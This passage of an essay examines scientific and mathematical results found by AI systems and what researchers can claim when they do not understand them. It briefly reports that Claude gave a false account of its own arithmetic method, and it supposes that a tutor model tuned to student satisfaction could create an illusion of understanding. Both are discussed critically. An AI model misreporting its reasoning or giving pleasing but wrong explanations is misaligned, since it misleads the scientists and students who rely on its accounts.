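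Another approach is to compare designs for related tasks. An experiment for eight photons may contain features that matter only at that size, whereas a pattern that recurs with four, six and eight photons is more likely to be the principle. Arlt, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-Designing Quantum Experiments with Language Models*, trained a model to write that pattern as a short Python program. Similarly, a program that repeats "draw a line, then turn by 360/*N* degrees" *N* times can draw any regular polygon.

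Finding an experiment that produces a given quantum state is hard, but calculating which state a given experiment produces is easy. The researchers therefore generated random programs, ran each one for the three smallest sizes, and calculated the resulting states. They used the resulting 56 million examples to train a transformer with 133 million weights to predict the program from its three states. They then gave it the first three states from each of 20 families that interest physicists. For each family, it wrote between 800 and 2,500 programs, which the researchers checked by simulation at five sizes.

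| Best program for the family | Families |
|---|---|
| Correct at all five sizes, rule already known | 4 |
| Correct at all five sizes, rule previously unknown | 2 |
| Correct for the first three sizes only | 6 |
| Wrong within the first three sizes | 8 |

People had already found general rules for four of the families, and the model rediscovered all four. It also solved two of the other 16 families, and some of the remaining 14 may have no solution with the allowed parts. Working for five sizes doesn't prove that a program works for every size, but the programs are short enough for a physicist to see which building block each one repeats and check whether the pattern should continue.

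One of the two new rules is for states in which no two neighbouring particles have "spin up". The states for four, six and eight photons have 5, 8 and 13 terms. The next should have 21, because each number is the sum of the previous two. But 5, 8 and 13 also fit the formula *n*² + 4, which gives 20 next. As with green and grue, the first three cases don't determine the fourth. Arlt and colleagues say this ambiguity is why six programs matched all three examples and then departed from the intended family. Training on more than three sizes would rule out some of the alternative formulas, but not all of them.

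A program that works is useful even if it doesn't reflect how the model found the answer, as with Claude's account of carrying the 1. Arlt and colleagues' programs are instructions for building experiments, so physicists can test them without knowing the model's internal concepts. The physicists still have to work out the physics behind the repeated block.

Readable code can also include useless parts. For a family called the Dyck 1 states, the best program added crystals that did not affect the result, and the researchers had to remove them. After the third size, the program no longer produced the intended states, but it still produced valid quantum states, which random set-ups generally don't. Arlt and colleagues suggest that such unintended continuations may be new families worth studying.

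## Mathematical proofs found by machines

Arlt and colleagues could test each program at five sizes but not at every size. A mathematical proof covers all cases, and in 2026 language models began to prove results that mathematicians had sought for decades. One can ask whether such a proof is correct, whether a specialist can follow each step, and whether anyone knows why the result holds. These questions used to be closely linked. *Even more on AI and math*, a post on the blog aifails, points out that before computers, the best way to be sure of a theorem was to understand why it was true. A computer can now confirm a proof that nobody has read.

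### A network that showed where to look

In an earlier kind of collaboration, the machine found a pattern and people did the mathematics. In *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021) looked for a link between two ways of describing knots, which mathematicians treat as closed loops in space. One is the knot's signature, a whole number calculated from a drawing of the loop. The other is its hyperbolic invariants, such as volume, which measure the geometry of the space around the loop.

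The researchers trained a network to predict the signature from the hyperbolic invariants. It was right 78% of the time, far more often than chance, so the two had to be connected. Gradients, as in the simplest heat maps, showed that the prediction depended mostly on three numbers. A second network that received only these three did about as well. The three numbers describe a tube around the knot. Two of them form a complex number *μ* for the short way round the tube, and the third, *λ*, is for the way along it. The mathematicians on the team combined them into a quantity they called the slope:

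slope = real part of *λ*/*μ*

They guessed that the signature *σ* is about half the slope, with an error that depends on the volume:

|2*σ* − slope| < *c*₁ × volume + *c*₂

The guess held for several large collections of knots, but the mathematicians then constructed knots that broke it. They proved a corrected version:

|2*σ* − slope| ≤ *c* × volume / (injectivity radius)³

The injectivity radius measures roughly how narrow the space around the knot gets. Mathematicians came up with the slope and the proof themselves, without getting either from the network, so they understood the theorem.

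### The unit-distance counterexample

In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946. He had asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid with spacing 1, each point has four others at distance 1, which gives about 2*n* pairs. Shrinking the grid gives more. Since 65 = 1² + 8² = 4² + 7², each point has 16 others at distance √65, so a grid scaled to make this distance 1 has about 8*n* pairs. Numbers that are sums of two squares in even more ways do better still. But the gain is slow, and the number of pairs grows as

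*n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*)

where the exponent creeps back towards 1 as *n* increases. Erdős believed that no arrangement could do essentially better. According to Alberto (2026), in *The Month AI Conquered Math*, OpenAI reported an infinite family of examples with a "polynomial improvement", meaning that the exponent stays above 1 by a fixed amount.

Sums of two squares already belong to number theory, and the new construction uses a more advanced branch of it, algebraic number theory. Marcus's *Checking the math behind OpenAI and Anthropic’s latest headlines* quotes the computer scientist Cal Newport, who says mathematicians had to find the counterexample in a long transcript of the model's reasoning and rewrite it as a concise proof. One of those mathematicians, Thomas Bloom, explained that people had missed it because most shared Erdős's belief that the conjecture was true and tried to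 prove it, whereas the model kept extending known techniques in a direction they might have dismissed.

Will Sawin improved the result within days, which is good evidence that mathematicians understood the idea well enough to use it. The Intrinsic Perspective's *But Dumbo could already fly?* recounts how another mathematician got ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, a model that was already publicly available, to reproduce the result.

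### A simple reason for a puzzling sum

Sand and other collections of particles can jam, or go from flowing to rigid without forming a crystal. In 2014 Giorgio Parisi and a fellow physicist noticed that two important numbers in their model of jamming, *a* and *b*, always added to 1. This suggested that two different theories described the same thing, but nobody could prove it.

The researchers eventually turned to Claude. The Israeli news site Kikar reports that they first asked it to reproduce old calculations, then to prove the relation. Claude soon proposed an approach that was essentially right, but the proof contained mistakes and took about 40 exchanges to complete. The reason for the relation turned out to be simple, though the researchers had expected a deep hidden structure. The physicist Francesco Zamponi admitted that the reason had been in front of them all along. Experts can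 therefore fail for years to prove a result whose proof is easy to understand once found.

### What a proof checker guarantees

People read the unit-distance and jamming proofs closely. Many later proofs came with a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions, earlier theorems and a few basic axioms. Unless the kernel has a bug, an accepted theorem, as written, follows from those axioms, whoever or whatever wrote the proof.

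The theorem as written may not be the intended one. Goldbach's conjecture says that every even number *n* above 2 is the sum of two primes. Someone might encode this in Lean as "there are primes *p* and *q* with *n* − *p* − *q* = 0". But Lean's natural numbers can't be negative, and it defines 10 − 11 as 0. Then 10 − 11 − 11 is also 0, and any two large enough primes satisfy the condition. The kernel would accept a very short proof of this statement, but that wouldn't prove Goldbach's conjecture. Reviewers have to check for such errors, as well as for unfinished steps and extra assumptions in the code.

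Lean also does not check that an accompanying paper gives the same argument as the code. On 8 September OpenAI released a solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The problem is whether a smooth flow can break down under the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI's solution is for a fluid on which an outside force acts, a version that the official problem allows. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge then showed that the Lean code did not correspond to the paper. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that Hansen still thinks the code contains a valid solution, and that OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

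If so, mathematicians who study the paper are studying a different argument from the one Lean checked, and that argument needs its own check. On 20 November, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic announced a stronger result on the same problem. Under the Clay Institute's present rules, a solution can win the prize only if at least two years have passed since it appeared in a qualifying publication and mathematicians have come to accept it. OpenAI's solution therefore can't win before the autumn of 2028.

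### Hundreds of results at once

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, many with Lean proofs. According to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026), a single model tried about 4,000 problems, mostly with the same prompt, and used an average of three hours' worth of computing for each solution it found. The manuscripts form 372 families of related results. OpenAI soon withdrew three that had no Lean proofs, which left 719. In late November, Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* put the number of significant results at 706, which may reflect further withdrawals or a different way of counting.

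The best-known result concerns the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how closely the primes follow their average distribution. The Riemann hypothesis, proposed in 1859, is that all the zeros have real part ½, except those at the negative even numbers. OpenAI's model proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which is that no zero has a real part above some fixed number less than 1. The number theorist James Maynard called the result the most important in analytic number theory for a century, according to *A New Age of Mathematics Has Arrived* (Ball, 2026).

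One specialist who spent a week on each of the 722 manuscripts would need nearly 14 years to read them all. Many specialists can share the work, but they also have to follow other announcements. On 26 October OpenAI said that its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, rests on sound mathematics. The company kept the 1,147-page proof private while five physicists decided what to do with it, so outsiders couldn't check it. Three days later, mathematicians at a meeting at the Royal Society in London complained about the secrecy and about almost impenetrable papers.

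### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consisted of 17,374,215 lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with a four-page note but no conventional paper. Reading it at one line a second, without stopping, would take about 201 days.

The computer checks were much faster. HeadTopics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) reports that two independent checkers accepted the proof, nanoda in about 28 minutes and con-leche in just over three. The next day, the communities behind Lean and Mathlib, its main library of mathematics, certified that the statement and the proof were correct. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) adds that con-leche comes with a formal proof that it can't accept an incorrect proof.

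The checkers also guarded against the kind of mistake in the Goldbach example. They confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was identical to the version of the Riemann hypothesis already in Mathlib and relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. Andrew Sutherland of MIT used the theorem to derive other statements known to be equivalent to the hypothesis, which is a good test of whether the code states it correctly.

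Human understanding lags far behind the argument itself. Alpöge wrote that he was presenting it "before having mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". He had started from Sergei Stepanov's 1969 proof of a similar statement in a simpler setting. That proof uses a technique from calculus that does not work for whole numbers. Alpöge describes the replacement for this technique as a long chain of "theta lifts", a kind of mathematical transformation, and credits Claude with working out how long the chain had to be. But his account of some parts comes from a machine-written summary and, he warned, "might make zero sense", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic mathematician claims he and Claude proved Riemann Hypothesis* reports.

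By December, the Clay Institute had not decided whether to award its prize. IBTimes Australia's *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Maynard said he was excited that someone had solved the problem but found the proof "slightly unsatisfying", and noted that no human yet fully understood it. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has released a draft explanation of the proof's methods, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026).

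Most mathematicians already believed the Riemann hypothesis, so the explanation a proof provides could be more valuable than the confirmation. IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* quotes Héctor Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile, who hopes that a proof people understand would complete a partial dictionary between branches of mathematics, "something like a Rosetta Stone".

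Mathematicians confirmed the machine's proof in a day because they didn't have to understand it. In late November they were still working through a rival proof, a 900-page draft that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI.

### From 60 pages to a short proof

Specialists made much faster progress with the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, which concerns how much faster quantum computers can be than ordinary ones. Suppose a quantum algorithm may look up only *T* bits of its input. The probability that it answers "yes" is then a polynomial *p* in the input bits, with values between 0 and 1 and degree at most 2*T*. The influence of bit *i* is

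average of (*p*(*x*) − *p*(*x* with bit *i* flipped))²

over all inputs *x*. The conjecture says that if *p* has low degree and varies noticeably, some bit must have a noticeable influence. An ordinary algorithm could then look up the most influential bit, fix its value, and repeat until *p* was nearly constant. On most inputs, it would need only polynomially more look-ups than the quantum algorithm. Larger speed-ups would require inputs with some special structure.

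*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) gives a proof found by instances of an unreleased Anthropic model. David Turturean, of the company Physical Superintelligence, chose the problem and built the system in which the instances worked together. The instances wrote the first complete proof on the third day, and Lean has checked the final version.

The proof uses fractional certificates. A certificate for an input gives each bit a weight, such that changing any set of bits changes *p* by no more than the set's total weight. Its cost is the sum of all the weights. Other researchers had already shown that a polynomial of low degree has cheap certificates. The new step shows that cheap certificates force some bit to be influential. For a function *f* that is always 0 or 1,

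largest influence ≥ 4 × (average of 1/cost where *f* = 1, counting other inputs as 0) × (the same where *f* = 0)

For example, let *f* be 1 only if both of two bits are 1.

| Input | *f* | Weights | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 2 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 0, 0 | 0 | ½, ½ | 1 |

The first average is ¼ × ½ = 1/8 and the second is ¾, so the inequality guarantees an influence of at least 4 × 1/8 × ¾ = 3/8. Each bit's true influence is ½, because flipping it changes *f* exactly when the other bit is 1. To apply the inequality to *p*, the proof turns *p* into such a function by recording whether *p*'s value is above some threshold.

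Turturean posted the 60-page preprint on 6 November, after sharing the proof with specialists. Four of those specialists wrote an explanation, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), which divides the proof into four main steps and relates each to known results. They used Anthropic's public models to help them understand the proof. On 10 November, three other researchers released a proof only a few pages long, *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder, 2026). They had spent four months on their own approach with help from ChatGPT but lacked one ingredient, which Turturean's inequality supplied.

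Writing *v* for the variance of *p* and *d* for its degree, the versions guarantee the following influence, up to a constant factor:

| Version | Influence of some bit |
|---|---|
| First complete machine proof | *v*⁸/*d*¹² |
| Turturean's preprint | *v*^(5/2)/*d*⁶ |
| Blanc and colleagues | *v*⁸/*d*¹² |
| Huffstutler and colleagues | *v*¹²/*d*¹² |

Since *v* is at most ¼, a higher power of *v* gives a weaker guarantee. Blanc and colleagues chose a weaker bound to make the main ideas clearer.

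The explanation is incomplete. At one point the proof has to match inputs with each other in a particular way. It shows that a suitable matching exists because a certain determinant, a number calculated from a large table, is not zero. But this gives no direct rule for making the match, and Turturean lists finding one as an open problem. Scott Aaronson, who proposed the conjecture with Andris Ambainis, said he considered the proof correct but did not fully understand it, according to UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*.

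### Concepts, length or number?

None of these cases clearly involves a concept that people can't grasp. In each, the machine found something people had missed but could understand with concepts they had or could quickly learn. The model that found the Aaronson–Ambainis proof began with results from the literature, including a lemma by David Reimer, and the new inequality fits on one line. The unit-distance counterexample extended known techniques, and the jamming proof turned out to be simple.

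Formal proofs also differ from the other machine-found results in that they can't rely on a concept nobody can write down, because Lean requires every new notion in a proof to be defined in terms of earlier ones. But a reader may follow a definition without seeing why anyone would want it. The pendulum's variables *u* and *v* also had exact definitions, yet they made its motion harder to understand.

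Length and poor exposition explain much more of the difficulty. They are the obvious obstacles to understanding the Riemann proof, and the Navier–Stokes paper did not match its own Lean code. Lean can make this worse because mathematicians can get credit for publishing a result before they can explain it. Computational Complexity (2026), a blog on theoretical computer science, describes researchers using Lean to time-stamp their claim to a theorem before they write it up properly.

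The number of results is a separate problem, because even a clear proof needs a reader with the right background. In August OpenAI released ten results, including one on games that two players with entangled particles play many times at once. Henry Yuen had proved in 2016 that the players' chance of winning every game shrinks at least polynomially with the number of games, and had always meant to return to whether it shrinks exponentially. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen says he presumes the machine's proof that it does is correct, although he had not yet had time to study it.

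In a passage reproduced in Freedom Bunker's *HOLY SH*T* (2026), Aaronson wrote that old questions were now getting "straight-up answered, rather than slowly illuminated with a drip-drip-drip of clues". Specialists used to have years to learn the surrounding ideas from partial results before a final proof arrived. Seven specialists were soon explaining or shortening the Aaronson–Ambainis proof, but few fields could give that much attention to each of OpenAI's 372 families of results.

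The evidence is biased towards familiar concepts, because we can judge only the proofs that people have explained. An unfamiliar idea would most likely be in a proof nobody has yet understood, and the chain of theta lifts in the Riemann proof may be such an idea. Trying to shorten that proof could help to settle this. If mathematicians can shorten it using notions they already have, its length was probably the main obstacle to understanding it. If they first need to adopt a new definition from the machine's proof, and that definition then helps them prove other theorems, they will have learned a new concept.

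## What scientists can claim when they do not share the model's concepts

Mathematicians can accept a machine's proof before they understand it if the proof assistant Lean has checked every step. Other sciences have no such checker, so when a network produces a result that scientists can't explain, they have to decide how much to claim about it.

Suppose chemists train a network on laboratory tests, and it gives a high score to a molecule that nobody had considered as an antibiotic. The chemists don't know what the network responded to. They could still make any of four claims, listed from weakest to strongest.

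| Claim | What it means here | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|---|
| It predicts | Molecules with high scores kill the bacterium more often than others do | Tests on new molecules, including unfamiliar kinds |
| It allows control | Changing a molecule in a certain way makes it more deadly to the bacterium | Experiments that make the change |
| It is justified | The molecule cures infections | Trials that would convince someone who had never heard of the network |
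| It explains | Chemists know how the molecule kills the bacterium | A mechanism they can state, test and apply to other cases |

The order is rough, since astronomers can explain an eclipse but can't control one. Still, evidence for a weaker claim is usually not enough for a stronger one.

### Prediction and control

Suppose 30 of the network's top 100 molecules kill the bacterium, compared with 2 of 100 chosen at random. If 40 of the top 100 are close relatives of penicillin and account for 28 of the successes, only 2 of the other 60 work. The network is good at recognising relatives of penicillin but may be little better than chance at finding anything new, so the chemists should report the two groups separately.

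To claim that a feature controls an outcome, scientists have to change that feature in the world. Altering a network's input shows only how the network responds. Editing eyeliner out of a photograph can change a classifier's prediction of low haemoglobin, but wiping it off the person's face doesn't change their haemoglobin level. Similarly, to claim that a group of atoms makes a molecule act against bacteria, chemists would have to make the molecule with and without that group and test both versions on bacteria.

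Climate scientists can't run such an experiment on the whole Earth. In *Digging deeper with deep learning?* (2025), the philosopher Claus Beisbart discusses a study in which Knüsel and Baumberger instead used a model trained on monthly temperatures and on the factors that change how much energy enters the atmosphere. They ran the model with and without the human contribution to those factors, and it reproduced the observed warming only when that contribution was included. If the model is accurate, this suggests that human activity is at least part of the cause.

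The inference also requires that no other cause changes along with the one the researchers switch off. Beisbart points out that researchers can be confident of this only if they already know a lot about the right explanation. Even then, they have found one cause, but not the mechanism that connects it to the warming.

### Justification without the model

The philosopher Eamon Duede argues that an opaque model can guide scientists to a discovery that they then justify by other means. On his view, it doesn't matter that nobody can explain where the idea came from, just as it wouldn't matter if a chemist had dreamed it. The knot theorem fits this view well, because mathematicians used the network to find where to look and then supplied the proof themselves. The unit-distance counterexample and the retinal measurements also fit, because people could check them without trusting a model.

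In *A panel discussion on AI for science*, the theorist Srolovitz says he used to think of AI as anti-scientific because it often gave answers without understanding. He now thinks that many trustworthy answers can provide hints, much as a simulation lets a theorist see the answer before developing a theory.

A result can be well justified long before anyone explains it. In *The Legibility Problem* (2026), the computational biologist Matthew Carter gives the example of metformin, a diabetes drug that millions of people have taken over more than 70 years. Scientists still don't fully understand how it works, but doctors have good reasons to prescribe it because its history runs from herbal medicine through chemical purification and animal studies to clinical trials.

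Duede's approach depends on having another way to check the result, and the time and money to use it. A network can score a million molecules in the time it takes to set up one trial. There may be no other way to check tomorrow's weather forecast before it is needed, so forecasters have to rely on the network's record. A good record can justify that trust, but mainly in conditions similar to those in which it was achieved. KataGo had a superhuman record at Go, but it lost when opponents steered games toward ring-shaped groups of stones.

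### Evidence and opacity

Even if scientists justify a result by other means, they may want to know whether the network itself can help them understand the world. Sullivan (2022) argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that it can, even when nobody knows in detail how it works. In her view, the main limit on understanding is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to what it describes.

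She starts with a model that is fully understood. In 1971 the economist Thomas Schelling wanted to know whether neighbourhoods could become segregated through individual preferences alone. He placed two types of coin on a board and moved any coin if more than 70% of its neighbours were of the other type. A coin with eight neighbours moves if only two match it but stays if three do. Although these preferences are mild, the board ends up segregated.

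The model shows how segregation could arise. To claim that real neighbourhoods became segregated this way, social scientists needed evidence that people actually move for the reasons the model assumes, and they got limited evidence of this only about twenty years later. Knowing exactly how the coins moved could not provide that evidence. It also doesn't matter whether someone runs the model with coins or on a computer, so people can learn from it without knowing every detail of how it works.

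Sullivan then compares three networks that she considers equally opaque.

| Network | What it does | Evidence linking it to the world |
|---|---|---|
| Melanoma classifier | Identifies skin cancer from photographs | Strong: doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer |
| Deep Patient | Predicts 78 medical problems from health records | Mixed: it seems to track doctors' decisions as well as disease |
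| Sexual-orientation classifier | Distinguishes gay from straight people in dating-site photographs | Weak: it responds partly to grooming and to how people pose |

Deep Patient did badly at predicting diabetes without complications. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors screen for diabetes so routinely that having had a test reveals little about the patient. The sexual-orientation classifier's developers presented their results as support for a theory about prenatal hormones. But hormones can't explain a grooming habit, and Sullivan says that other evidence counts against the theory. Both this classifier and the melanoma classifier are opaque, but people can learn much more about the world from the melanoma classifier, so something other than opacity must explain the difference.

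This is a good argument that evidence matters, but it doesn't show that opacity is harmless, because all three networks are equally opaque. A better test would compare a transparent model with an opaque one backed by equally strong evidence. Sullivan accepts that people would understand little from a model if they knew only its inputs and outputs. She thinks heat maps can provide enough of an outline of how an image classifier works, but some kinds of heat map barely change when researchers randomise a network's weights.

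Florian Boge raises a problem that more evidence would do less to solve. He argues that networks develop stand-ins for concepts, internal structures that serve some of the functions concepts serve for people. A network might succeed because it has a stand-in for something real that its users don't recognise. Boge thinks practitioners have barely noticed this problem. Dermatologists can study whether a mole's edge is related to cancer because they know what an edge is, but they couldn't design such a study for a feature they couldn't pick out.

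According to Beisbart, Boge suggested in 2022 that a network might improve understanding under three conditions. Scientists would have to understand its inputs and outputs, know what it represents, and connect this to an underlying mechanism. Beisbart adds that the network must also use what it represents, which a successful probe does not establish.

### An explanation inside the network

Beisbart asks what it would take for a scientist to understand why something happens just by running a trained network. His main example is a set of 32 networks that forecast four weather variables for the whole globe. Their forecasts were only slightly worse than those of a leading conventional model, although their developers used almost no knowledge of how weather works. He writes out the reasoning behind a forecast as an argument:

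1. The weather now has these values.
2. Later weather depends on present weather in the way that the network's function *f* specifies.
3. Therefore the weather tomorrow will have those values.

The second step may well be true, but it doesn't include a law, a cause or a mechanism. A conventional simulation uses the Navier–Stokes equations for this step, and they also describe many other flows. Those equations may be encoded somewhere in *f*, but nobody can tell without examining the network.

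According to Beisbart, someone who understands why an event happened has a correct explanation of it, accepts that explanation with good reason, and can draw conclusions from it. The table applies these conditions to the two kinds of forecast.

| Condition | Simulation | Network |
|---|---|---|
| There is an explanation | Yes, based on known equations | Unknown |
| It is correct | Physicists have tested the equations widely | Scientists can check only the forecasts |
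| Scientists accept it with good reason | Yes | They can at most have reason to think that there is one |
| They can reason with it | Often, at least roughly | No, because they can't state it |

Beisbart compares the scientist to someone who trusts that Berta knows where the party is. That person may have good reason to trust her, but trust alone isn't enough to get them to the party.

He considers Lemos and colleagues' network for the solar system a special case of "explanation in, explanation out", because they built much of Newton's mechanics into it. He has no objection in principle to the argument that a network that predicted an extremely wide range of phenomena would have to contain the right laws, but he thinks present networks are too narrow for it to apply. The transformer that predicted orbits almost perfectly but failed to recover the law of gravitation supports his caution.

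Beisbart's dispute with Sullivan is partly about what "understanding" means. He accepts that networks can reveal connections, and that scientists can build explanations from what they learn by running a network many times. But knowing that a medical record predicts a disease doesn't tell a doctor why the patient has it. Beisbart's stricter standard suits the claim that a result explains something, while Sullivan's account is more useful for judging how much evidence supports a weaker claim.

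Asimov Press' *Designing AI for Disruptive Science* illustrates what the strongest claim adds. James Clerk Maxwell replaced a patchwork of laws about electricity and magnetism with four short equations. The equations implied the existence of undetected waves, which later became the basis for radio. The essay argues that a system trained on electromagnetic measurements might have predicted those measurements perfectly without ever discovering radio.

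### Testing understanding by teaching

Beisbart's condition about reasoning draws partly on the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. They hold that scientists understand a phenomenon if they have a theory of it and can recognise the theory's characteristic consequences without exact calculation. For example, someone who understands gases knows that heating a sealed container raises the pressure inside, without calculating by how much.

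Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022) use this criterion in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence* because one can test it by observing what scientists can do. By this standard, finding the best battery material ever made would not count as understanding if chemists could not apply the principle behind it elsewhere. Getting a machine to rediscover a known law is not enough either, because its programmers already know the law and may unintentionally steer the machine towards it.

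They reviewed published work and asked dozens of scientists how computers had helped them reach new ideas. From this they describe three roles:

- A computational microscope shows what experiments can't yet reveal. Simulations of the coronavirus's spike protein, for example, changed how researchers think about glycans, the sugar chains attached to it.
- A source of inspiration produces a surprise that people then make sense of. A computer search for forms of ammonia under high pressure found alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄ instead of the expected NH₃. The researchers recognised this as spontaneous ionisation, which is common in acid–base chemistry, and scientists can now use the idea without a simulation.
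- An agent of understanding would generalise from what it found and apply the lesson to new problems itself. In 2022 the researchers knew of no example.

They propose a test for recognising such an agent, involving a teacher, a student and a referee. The teacher, which may be a machine, explains a theory and its main consequences to a human student. The referee then questions the teacher and the student separately. If the referee can't distinguish the quality of their explanations across various situations, the teacher has understood the theory.

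The test's great advantage is that a long list of correct answers isn't enough to pass it. But Krenn and colleagues set aside whether the explanation is true, noting that false theories may also lead to real understanding. A machine could therefore teach an appealing mistake so well that the student explained it as clearly as a true theory. To support a scientific claim, someone would also have to compare the theory's predictions with new observations.

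The researchers believe that a machine that truly understands something will always be able to teach it to people, however far beyond present knowledge it is. This is in doubt for concepts like the hypothetical ones Pierucci and colleagues describe. If a machine used such a concept successfully but failed to teach it, we could not tell from the test whether the cause was the machine's lack of understanding, its poor teaching or the student's limits.

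### Results that nobody can follow

In the excerpt from Grace Huckins's book that Newsroom America summarised in November 2026, Krenn warned more starkly that computers will probably soon produce solutions in physics that physicists can no longer understand. He called this the "dystopia of future science" and said it was unacceptable, because the aim of physics is to understand everything from first principles. But he doesn't think it is inevitable, and he hopes that tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, will break such solutions into manageable pieces.

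This has already worked for the Aaronson–Ambainis proof, which specialists broke into steps with help from language models. It may not work for the machine-designed amplifier, whose stages apparently make sense only in combination. Krenn and Champion are more confident. They write that a machine's solution to a problem people can't solve "must contain new ideas and tricks" for people to learn. That seems too strong, because some designs may contain no general lesson.

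Carter's "legibility problem" is the risk that scientific knowledge generated by AI becomes incompatible with human understanding, perhaps because the systems express it in concepts unlike ours or in a form that suits other AI systems. He distinguishes this problem, which concerns the results a model produces, from that of seeing inside the model. The main danger is that useful discoveries could be lost in a mass of output that no institution can read or use.

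He suggests building places to store and question machine-generated findings, and systems that explain discoveries instead of making them. Together these would form a "translation layer" between human and machine science. He also wants researchers to study how the concepts used by communities of AI scientists change over time, to see where machine science diverges from human science.

Carter says that people can't use discoveries they can't interpret, but his own example, metformin, shows that interpreting a discovery need not mean understanding its mechanism. To prescribe metformin, a doctor has to know what it is, which patients it helps, what dose to give and what can go wrong. A new drug from an AI system could meet these requirements too, even if no one could explain how it works, as long as people could identify and test it.

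In *Science After Super Intelligence* (Nautilus, 2026), Christopher Kempes and David Krakauer ask what would be left for scientists to do if machines solved every practical problem. They imagine visitors from another planet who already know everything we hope to discover. Scientists would have more interesting work than ever, because just learning to communicate with the visitors would be hard, and learning what they know might take generations.

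They also point out that people kept playing chess after computers became unbeatable, and that nobody thinks less of a marathon runner because a fast car could cover the distance in about 12 minutes. In their view, people who expect machines to replace scientists see only the practical uses of science and overlook the search for understanding.

The comparison with sport supports this only up to a point. Having a car run a marathon would defeat the purpose of the event, but a patient will be glad of a cure whoever finds it. The comparison with the visitors is stronger, because learning from them would produce knowledge that people could use and build on. *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?* similarly argues that basic science should extract as much human insight as possible, while accepting that AI may someday represent parts of nature that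 people can't.

### When a model does the explaining

A language model is the obvious candidate for a translator. Been Kim and colleagues have proposed one that teaches people in dialogue. A written explanation is the same for everyone, but in a dialogue a student can ask for an example, say which step is unclear, or try out an idea and be corrected. This suits the idea that people learn best just beyond what they can do alone, which Kim also used with the grandmasters. Vzglyad reports that she considers the work urgent and wants her children to keep the ability to find things out for themselves.

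Lisa Messeri and Molly Crockett warn that AI can give scientists illusions of understanding, in which they believe they understand more than they do. A patient tutor could make this worse. Beisbart cites the philosopher J. D. Trout, who observed that a satisfying feeling of understanding has often accompanied explanations that explain very little. A tutor trained on its students' satisfaction may get better at producing that feeling whether or not its explanations are right.

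The danger is greatest when a model explains its own method. Claude, for example, gave a clear but false account of how it added two numbers, saying that it carried the 1. A student who asked follow-up questions might only have received more detail about carrying the 1.

Scientists can detect a wrong explanation by testing students on cases where it would mislead them. Suppose a tutor says that the chemists' network responds to a certain ring of atoms, when it really responds to electric charge. The two occur together in most of the molecules, so a student who believes the tutor will predict the network's scores very well on ordinary molecules and feel sure they understand it. The mistake will show only on molecules that have the ring or the charge but not both.

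To choose those molecules, someone has to think of charge as a rival explanation, which is hard if the network uses a concept nobody has. The chemists could instead pick molecules at random from unfamiliar families and have the student predict each score before seeing it. A run of confident wrong predictions would show that the explanation was incomplete, even if nobody could yet say what was missing. To test whether the student also understood the bacterium, the chemists would have to compare the student's predictions with laboratory results instead of the network's scores.

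### What a paper should report

Readers can judge a machine-found result only if the paper makes clear what people know about it and how they know it. Seven things are especially useful:

- Which of the four claims the researchers are making, and for what range of cases.
- What they built into the model, such as Newton's laws of motion in the solar-system study. A reader who didn't know about this would overestimate what the network had found.
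- How many candidates they examined before choosing this one, including those that failed. A striking difference that is the best of fourteen needs a retest more than one that researchers predicted in advance.
- What evidence would remain if the model turned out to be unreliable, and whether it comes from a different laboratory, hospital or population.
- Which experiments changed the model or its inputs, and which changed the thing under study.
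- Who or what wrote the explanation, and how people tested it. If a language model wrote it, readers also need to know whether it is meant to describe how the model reached the result or why the result is true.
- What nobody can explain yet. If researchers simplified a design to make sense of it, as with the gravitational-wave detector that lost half its sensitivity, they should say how much performance the simplification cost.

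For the imaginary antibiotic, the chemists might write that the network ranked the molecule in the top ten of 50,000, that two other laboratories confirmed it kills the bacterium, and that it cured infected mice. They would add that they hadn't tested it in people and didn't know which part of the bacterium it attacks or what the network had responded to.
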